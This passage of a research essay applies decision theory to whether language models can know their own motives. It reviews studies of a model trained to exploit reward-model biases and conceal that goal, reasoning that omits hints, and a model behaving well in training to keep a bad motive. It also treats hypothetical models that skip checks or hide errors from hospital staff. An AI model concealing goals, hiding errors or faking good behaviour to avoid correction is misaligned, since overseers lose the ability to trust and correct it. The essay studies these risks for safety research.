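Seeing the test questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Given the same questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.35, better than its own answers did. The models differed enough for self-knowledge to matter, since on some of the tests most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. When models worked from a description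 of the tests of harmful behaviour, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the models seem to rely on a general theory. Theirs is about how AI assistants behave, and they apply it to themselves with a flattering adjustment. This knowledge comes from training data and is not about the particular model.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some accurate predictions, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A problem with training self-knowledge into a model is that the training can change the motives the model is learning to report.

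*Looking Inward* (2024) reported a more encouraging result. Models trained to predict their own responses did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions adapted when researchers changed their behaviour. The two results are compatible, because predicting a response to one prompt is a different task from estimating a rate over many situations. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could predict its response by working it out internally and then extracting the property the question asks about. This process would reveal what the model was going to do but not why. That might be enough for Demski's version of the tickle defence, but not for Eells's.

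### A goal that the model never names

Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting biases in these scores, and to conceal that it was doing so. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked a later reconstruction of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, 100 general questions about itself. The reconstruction had 52 known behaviours that served the hidden objective, and it admitted to two of them in its answers.

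This silence does not show that the model lacked the knowledge, because its training also taught it to conceal the objective. Shenoy and colleagues tried to elicit what it knew with an introspection adapter, a small set of additional parameters. They had fine-tuned hundreds of other models to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter that made them all describe their behaviours when asked. With the adapter attached, the reconstructed model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, the goal that connected the behaviours.

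Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out knowledge that a model already has, since even a very small adapter works fairly well. But it also leads models to report behaviours they don't have, especially when no behaviour has been implanted. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that introspection adapters missed some of seven implanted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. They trained a separate adapter for each fine-tuned model, using the data that had produced its behaviour. These adapters detected all seven behaviours and reported false ones about half as often.

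Adapters like these help people examine a model. They help less with the model's own choices, because a model that acts without the adapter does not have the report when it chooses. A list of habits also falls short of the self-knowledge Eells had in mind. Someone who knows 16 things she tends to do, but not the desire behind them, may still learn about that desire from her next action.

### States placed in the activations

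Fine-tuning can change a model's reports directly, as Morris and Plunkett warn. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to avoid this by changing the activations of several of Anthropic's Claude models while they were running. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an "injected thought". Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes before it mentioned the word, and then identified the concept correctly.

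At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Without an injection, the standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post suggested that an injection might make a model inclined to talk about dust, and that saying yes would let it do so. Lindsey then told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about the injected concept whichever answer it gave. It still succeeded in 18 percent of trials.

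Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to motives. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from just before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used those earlier internal activations to judge its intention, rather than inferring it from its outputs. However, the model made this judgement after the word had appeared, and Lindsey could induce it to claim an intention it never had.

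In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) later repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each model, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama detected 31.7 percent, with no false alarms. But Qwen correctly named the concept at most 13.9 percent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 percent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in about three quarters of cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

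In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models specifically detect interference with their activations. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt rather than by altering its activations. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models' predictions may not have relied on introspection.

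A model can also fail to report information that is present in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier that read the activations found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1 percent. After further training, the model reached 89.6 percent, but only 37.7 percent when the change was made six layers later in the network. The classifier beat chance even on a network with random parameters, so the alteration is easy to detect, and a model that learns to report it may not be able to report anything else about itself.

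*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) further supports the idea of genuine self-monitoring. It identifies internal components that causally affect whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names. The reports are therefore unlikely to be lucky guesses, but they still concern changes that researchers made from outside.

That matters because a motive acquired in training is part of how the model normally works, whereas an injected thought about dust is out of place in a conversation about something else. If models mainly detect that something is unusual, they might notice an injected desire but miss one that has influenced every choice they made. A tickle also needs the right content, because a smoker who noticed only that she felt odd would not know whether she had the craving.

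### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give them another way to learn their motives in time to take them into account. Researchers test how complete this reasoning is by adding a hint to a question. When the hint influences the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning of 12 models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 such cases (69.7 percent). The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on the grading method. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's rate was 81.0 percent with a language model as judge, but 71.9 percent under a different grading procedure.

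*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 influenced cases.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss the hint about two thirds of the time. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.9 percent of cases, but this study searched for keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without identifying it as an influence on the answer. That may be why the figure is higher than the 69.7 percent in *Lie to Me*.

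A model that learns about a motive from its written reasoning is inferring it from its own outputs. Unlike an inference from past bets, the model can make this one before it answers. If it has written that it wants to please the user, it can take that into account in what it writes next. Joyce's agent at the Psychopath Button similarly takes into account her growing inclination to press. But a hint is text the model has just read, and a motive stored in its parameters is probably harder to put into words. When such a motive affects the answer and the reasoning does not mention it, the model is like the smoker whose lesion also influences her in ways she does not notice.

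## Whether a trained model can screen off evidence about its motives

Suppose training has left a language model with a motive, M, that its developers did not intend. M influences both the model's next choice and something else the model cares about, which the choice cannot affect. Eells thought a smoker's self-knowledge could make smoking uninformative about the lesion. The question here is whether the model's reasoning before it chooses could likewise make its choice uninformative about M.

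### A check that can safely be skipped

A model has nearly finished a piece of software and can either run a slow final check or skip it. The check would find nothing, so skipping it would only save the user an hour, which the model values at 5. Copies of the model also work in a hospital, where those with M, a desire to appear successful, are more likely to hide a serious error from the staff. The model values a hidden error at −100, and its choice about the check doesn't affect the hospital.

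Suppose the developer repeats the training 1,000 times from different random starting points, and 200 of the resulting models have M. Of these, 150 conclude from their reasoning that they should skip the check, as do 200 of the 800 models without M. Nine in ten models then act on their conclusion, and whether a model does so is unrelated to M.

| | Skip | Run the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
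| M | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No M | 240 | 560 | 800 |

The chance of a hidden error at the hospital is 0.5 with M and 0.1 without it. The causal graph has these arrows:

training → M → hidden error

training → decision rule → conclusion → act

M → decision rule

The chance of M is 140/380 = 0.368 if the model skips the check and 60/620 = 0.097 if it runs it. Under EDT, skipping scores 5 − 24.7 = −19.7 and running the check scores −13.9, so the model should run it. Under CDT, the chance of M is 0.2 and the chance of a hidden error is 0.18 whether or not the model runs the check. Skipping then scores −13 and running the check scores −18, so the model should skip it. EDT would also favor skipping if doing so raised the chance of M by less than 0.125 compared with running the check. M adds 0.4 to the chance of losing 100, so a smaller rise would add less than 5 to the expected loss, and skipping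 gains 5.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a general model of such problems for programs that act repeatedly. In the model, a hidden state influences both the agent's actions and its observations, and contains information about the agent that the agent cannot access. If the agent knows the hidden state for certain, EDT and CDT give its next act the same score.

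### Reading the logs

The model might learn about M from its earlier behaviour. In Everitt and colleagues' sequential versions of both CDT and EDT, an agent's past acts are evidence about the hidden state. The theories differ only in how they treat the act the agent is still considering.

Suppose the model can read logs of similar choices it has made. A model with M skips 70 percent of the time and a model without it 30 percent, so each skip in the logs multiplies the odds of M by 7/3 and each check multiplies them by 3/7. If the logs contain two more checks than skips, the model's credence in M falls from 0.2 to 0.044. If they contain five more skips than checks, it rises to 0.945. EDT recommends skipping in both cases. The logs do not screen off the act, since one more skip would still multiply the odds by 7/3, but this changes the model's credence little when it is already nearly certain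 about M.

This takes little evidence. Even if a hidden error meant a loss of 1,000, a surplus of five checks or eight skips would be enough. But the calculation assumes that the logged choices were independent of each other given M, and that the same version of the model made them under the same conditions. If the model suspected it was being tested, the logs may show only how it behaves when it expects someone to be watching.

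A model that follows EDT may also prefer not to read the logs. Suppose the logs would settle whether it has M. After reading them, the model would skip the check whatever it found, so reading them has an expected value of 5 − 18 = −13. Leaving them unread and running the check has an expected value of −13.9, so reading them is slightly better. But if a hidden error caused a loss of more than about 121, EDT would favor leaving the logs unread, because running the check would then be worth more as good news than an hour of the user's time. EDT recommends avoiding information in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

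Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that agents who follow EDT will often give something up to learn how closely their choices match other agents'. But the argument covers only evidence that leaves the expected strength of the correlation unchanged. Logs that settled whether the model had M would predictably reduce the correlation to zero.

Everitt and colleagues also define a version of EDT that conditions on the agent's whole future policy. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for and remove it. An agent using this version notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. A model that reasoned this way might turn down an audit of its motives because it knew it would always run its checks.

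### Conditioning on a conclusion

Without logs, the model could finish reasoning, note its conclusion, and take that into account before it acts. In the example, M influences the act only through the conclusion, so the conclusion screens off the act as evidence about M.

| What the model knows before it acts | P(M) if it skips | P(M) if it runs the check | EDT score of skipping | EDT score of running the check |
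|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training figures | 0.368 | 0.097 | −19.7 | −13.9 |
| Two more checks than skips in the logs | 0.097 | 0.019 | −8.9 | −10.8 |
| Five more skips than checks in the logs | 0.976 | 0.881 | −44.0 | −45.2 |
| It has concluded that it should skip | 0.429 | 0.429 | −22.1 | −27.1 |
| It has concluded that it should run the check | 0.077 | 0.077 | −8.1 | −13.1 |

EDT now recommends skipping the check, whichever conclusion the model has reached. This is awkward for a model that has just concluded that it should run the check. That conclusion has already given it favorable evidence about M, and running the check would add none, so the model has a reason to change its mind. If it does, its new conclusion may also be evidence about M.

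The strength of the evidence depends on which models change their minds. If all 650 models that first decided to run the check accept this argument, then accepting it gives no evidence about M. But M may make a model more receptive to any argument for skipping. Suppose 45 of the 50 models with M accept it, along with 180 of the 600 without M. The chance of M is then 0.2 for a model that accepts the argument and 0.012 for a model that rejects it. If the model can choose whether to accept the argument, accepting it and skipping scores −13 under EDT, while rejecting it and running the check scores −10.5. EDT therefore recommends rejecting the argument because of what accepting it would indicate, even if the argument is sound. Further reasoning could raise the same problem.

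Eells prevented this regress by assuming that whatever made the agent rational, including her training, outweighs any effect of the common cause on her decision rule. This could be true of a smoker, whose education did not give her the lesion. But a language model learned to reason in the same training that gave it M, so even if training has an overwhelming influence on its decision rule, that is no reason to think the rule is independent of M.

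### Kimi and the twin prisoner's dilemma

An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows that training can change which decision theory a model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes how the experimenters used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They wrote 32 prompts, nearly all versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of the model. In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1.

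The model produced 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47, a defecting answer scores 24/15 = 1.6, and the average is 0.75. Training reinforces answers that score above the average, so it favours defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

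In one prompt, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each vendor must hold its price or slash it. In an answer sampled at the first step of training, the model held its price, reasoning that the other vendor was a copy and would do whatever it did. In an answer from the 70th and last step, the model also noted that the vendors were identical, but it slashed its price, reasoning that this was better whatever the other vendor did. The payoffs were the same both times, but the model accepted a different argument.

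The change carried over to abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved after training from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32 percent of the answers that originally agreed only with EDT.

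This does not show that Kimi now follows CDT in general. A reader suggested that the model may partly have learned to associate CDT with moves that people call defection. Its answers also depended on the wording, so asking about its decision rule could produce conflicting answers. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, a web forum whose users mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no every time, before and after training.

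Other models state a firmer view. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. These were answers to a question about theory, so they don't show that the models choose as FDT recommends. The experimenters say the Kimi result shows only that the effect is possible. They designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training, where models are unlikely to play these games so directly.

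### Why the training favoured CDT

Training rewarded defection even though defection lowered the model's average score. A commenter on the experiment says this is expected from theoretical work such as *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explains that once a model's parameters are fixed, chance determines its answer on a particular attempt, so that answer is uncorrelated with what the copy does. The reader adds that training would not favour CDT if the copies shared random numbers and always gave matching answers.

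Reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with each other is very close to Demski's version of the tickle defence, in which an agent knows its policy and so learns from its act only how a random process came out. The training program holds the policy fixed by comparing answers that all come from the same model, so the model doesn't need to know its policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to choose like an agent that has screened off evidence about its motives, even though the model knows no more about them than before.

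Such a model would skip the check, as CDT recommends, but its confidence in CDT would not be independent support for that choice. Suppose a model like Kimi has a credence of 0.2 that it has been through this kind of training, and then concludes that CDT is correct. If models with this training are 3.4 times as likely to reach that conclusion as models without it, its credence should rise to 0.46. If the same training also tends to produce M, the conclusion is evidence of M too. An agent following CDT can accept this and still skip the check, since skipping leaves the hospital no worse off. An agent following EDT that could choose its decision theory would then have a reason to avoid CDT, because adopting it would be evidence of M.

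### Treating the act as an intervention

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model should treat its own acts as interventions. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model must then choose a box without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it opens, even though its chance of getting the prize is one half.

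Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model avoids it by using Pearl's do-operator to delete the arrow from the prize's location to the model's act, so its credence about the location stays at one half. If the model already knows where the prize is, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the effects of its acts but not from the acts themselves.

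That conclusion is right for the boxes because the prize's location influenced the expert but not the model. But M does influence the model's choice. A model that skips the check and keeps its credence in M at 0.2 has ignored evidence that its developers would use. Everitt and colleagues avoid this mistake by deleting the arrow only while the agent is choosing. Once the agent has acted, the act is part of its history and counts as evidence about the hidden state, even if the agent follows CDT.

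With that correction, treating the act as an intervention works as long as M makes no difference to what skipping would cause. But a desire to appear successful might well lead a model to overlook faults in its software. Suppose that if the model has M, skipping the check lets through a fault that reduces utility by 20. At a credence of 0.2 in M, skipping is better than running the check by 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 1, so CDT recommends skipping. If the model then concludes that it should skip, its credence in M rises to 0.429, and skipping is worse by 3.6. If it instead concludes that it should run the check, its credence falls to 0.077, and skipping is better by 3.5. The two acts are equally good at a credence of 0.25.

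This is the Psychopath Button with lower stakes, and Joyce's principle of Full Information applies. A model that follows CDT must take its own leanings into account, so it needs information about how strongly M affects them. Deleting the arrow does not supply that information. The model also may not get to choose whether to delete the arrow. Ortega and colleagues show that developers can train a system either to condition on its own acts or to treat them as interventions, depending on which errors they correct.

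### Intervening on the decision rule

FDT applies the do-operator to the agent's procedure instead of its act. Levinstein and Soares could not draw an arrow from a lesion to the output of FDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a kind of graph that has room for such an arrow. Each variable has a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. With A for the act, R for the rule and E[U] for expected utility, the three theories maximize:

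EDT: E[U | A = a, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(A = a), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

In the example, the operation do(R = r) deletes the arrows from training and from M into the decision rule, so M keeps its probability of 0.2. If M causes hidden errors other than through the decision rule, for instance by making the hospital copies less likely to notice their mistakes, FDT gives the same scores as CDT and recommends skipping.

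But the hospital copies run the same decision rule. If the rule is "skip any check that looks harmless", they may skip checks that matter. FDT then recommends running the check if the rule would raise the chance of a hidden error by more than 0.05. Whether FDT counts this effect depends on how broadly the model defines its options. MacDermott and colleagues have the agent choose a whole rule, covering every observation it might make, while Yudkowsky and Soares have it choose only the output for its present situation. The hospital copies are in a different situation, so on the narrower definition the choice about the check may not affect them. To use FDT, the model must know which of its copies' decisions depend on this one, though it doesn't need to know whether it has M.

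MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless form of EDT, which conditions on the decision rule instead of intervening on it, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on disputed problems such as the smoking lesion. The check example is a problem of this kind. If a model's conclusion is used as a proxy for its rule, updateless EDT favours a rule of running the check (−13.1) over a rule of skipping it (−22.1). FDT, on the reading in which M bypasses the rule, favours skipping (−13) over running (−18). The substitute therefore fails when training shapes both the motive and the rule.

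The theories also need different data. For EDT, a developer could train many models and record which skip checks and which hide errors. For CDT, the developer could assign acts to the models at random. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues cannot say what data would suffice, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge. The Kimi experiment comes closest to an intervention on a decision rule, because the experimenters altered how a model chooses and then looked for other changes. But they altered one physical copy of the model by further training, whereas an agent following FDT supposes that the change occurs everywhere its procedure runs.

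### Acts that change the motive

So far, the model's act has only revealed M. During training, an act can also change the model's later motives, because training may reinforce the act. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, that a bad act now could make similar acts more likely in future. They call this update-aware reasoning, and their best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning from elaborate reasoning about rewards.

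Causal decision theorists accept this kind of reasoning because it concerns an effect of the act. Suppose the model makes its choice about the check during training, and skipping it would raise the chance that later copies have M. CDT then recommends running the check if the increase is more than 0.125. EDT applied the same threshold to the evidence, but here the model would actually prevent hidden errors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A model or a developer would need such estimates to know whether the increase was large enough.

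If a deployed model runs a check because it wants to be the kind of model that runs checks, it may only be managing the news. In training, the same thought could be sound causal reasoning, and a model could easily confuse the two cases. The two kinds of reasoning can also occur together. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* lists examples of a model avoiding behaviour that training could reinforce, and of a model using its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded. The second is an inference from an act to a disposition, as in the medical Newcomb problems.

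GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman point out that a model with a bad motive could use similar reasoning to keep that motive. It would behave well in training so that training would not change its goals, and its good behaviour would then be very weak evidence of good motives.

### Conclusions as warning signs

A model could also follow a standing rule to treat certain conclusions as signs of corrupted values and not act on them. Under this rule, the model would use the conclusion as evidence about M instead of screening off such evidence, and it would not need to observe M directly.

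Whether such a rule helps depends on what the act causes. In the original example, 350 models conclude that they should skip the check. A rule against acting on this conclusion would leave each of them 5 worse off and prevent no hidden errors, so obeying it would be another way of managing the news. If M also hides a fault that causes a loss of 20, the rule would leave each of the 150 models with M better off by 15 and each of the 200 without it worse off by 5. The average gain would be about 3.6, so the rule is worthwhile even by CDT's standards.

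With this rule, developers can study many models and work out in advance which conclusions are suspicious, so no model has to judge its own reasoning while M is influencing it. But most of the models the rule restrains in this example have nothing wrong with them. A model with M might also reach the same act by an argument the rule doesn't mention, or M might weaken the model's commitment to the rule, since training produced both. Developers may also need to revise the list of suspicious conclusions. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes itself as "likely to change in important ways in the future". Forethought also expects the behaviour developers choose for present models to strongly influence later ones, so a badly chosen warning sign could still affect models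 after the document that contained it has been replaced.

A better rule might require the model to report a suspicious conclusion as well as refrain from acting on it. Suppose the developer can audit a model and remove M, if it is there, at a cost of 10. Removing M lowers the chance of a hidden error by 0.4, so an audit is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 for a model chosen at random, less than its cost. The audit is worth 0.429 × 40 = 17.1 for a model that has concluded that it should skip the check. EDT and CDT can both recommend reporting the conclusion, because the report would cause an audit that makes the hospital safer.

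This depends on models with M being willing to report themselves, and a model that wants to appear successful has a motive not to. If only 30 of the 150 models with M reported their conclusion, while 180 of the 200 models without M did, a model that reported would have a 0.143 chance of having M. An audit would then be worth 5.7, and the developer would do better to read the models' reasoning directly than to wait for reports.
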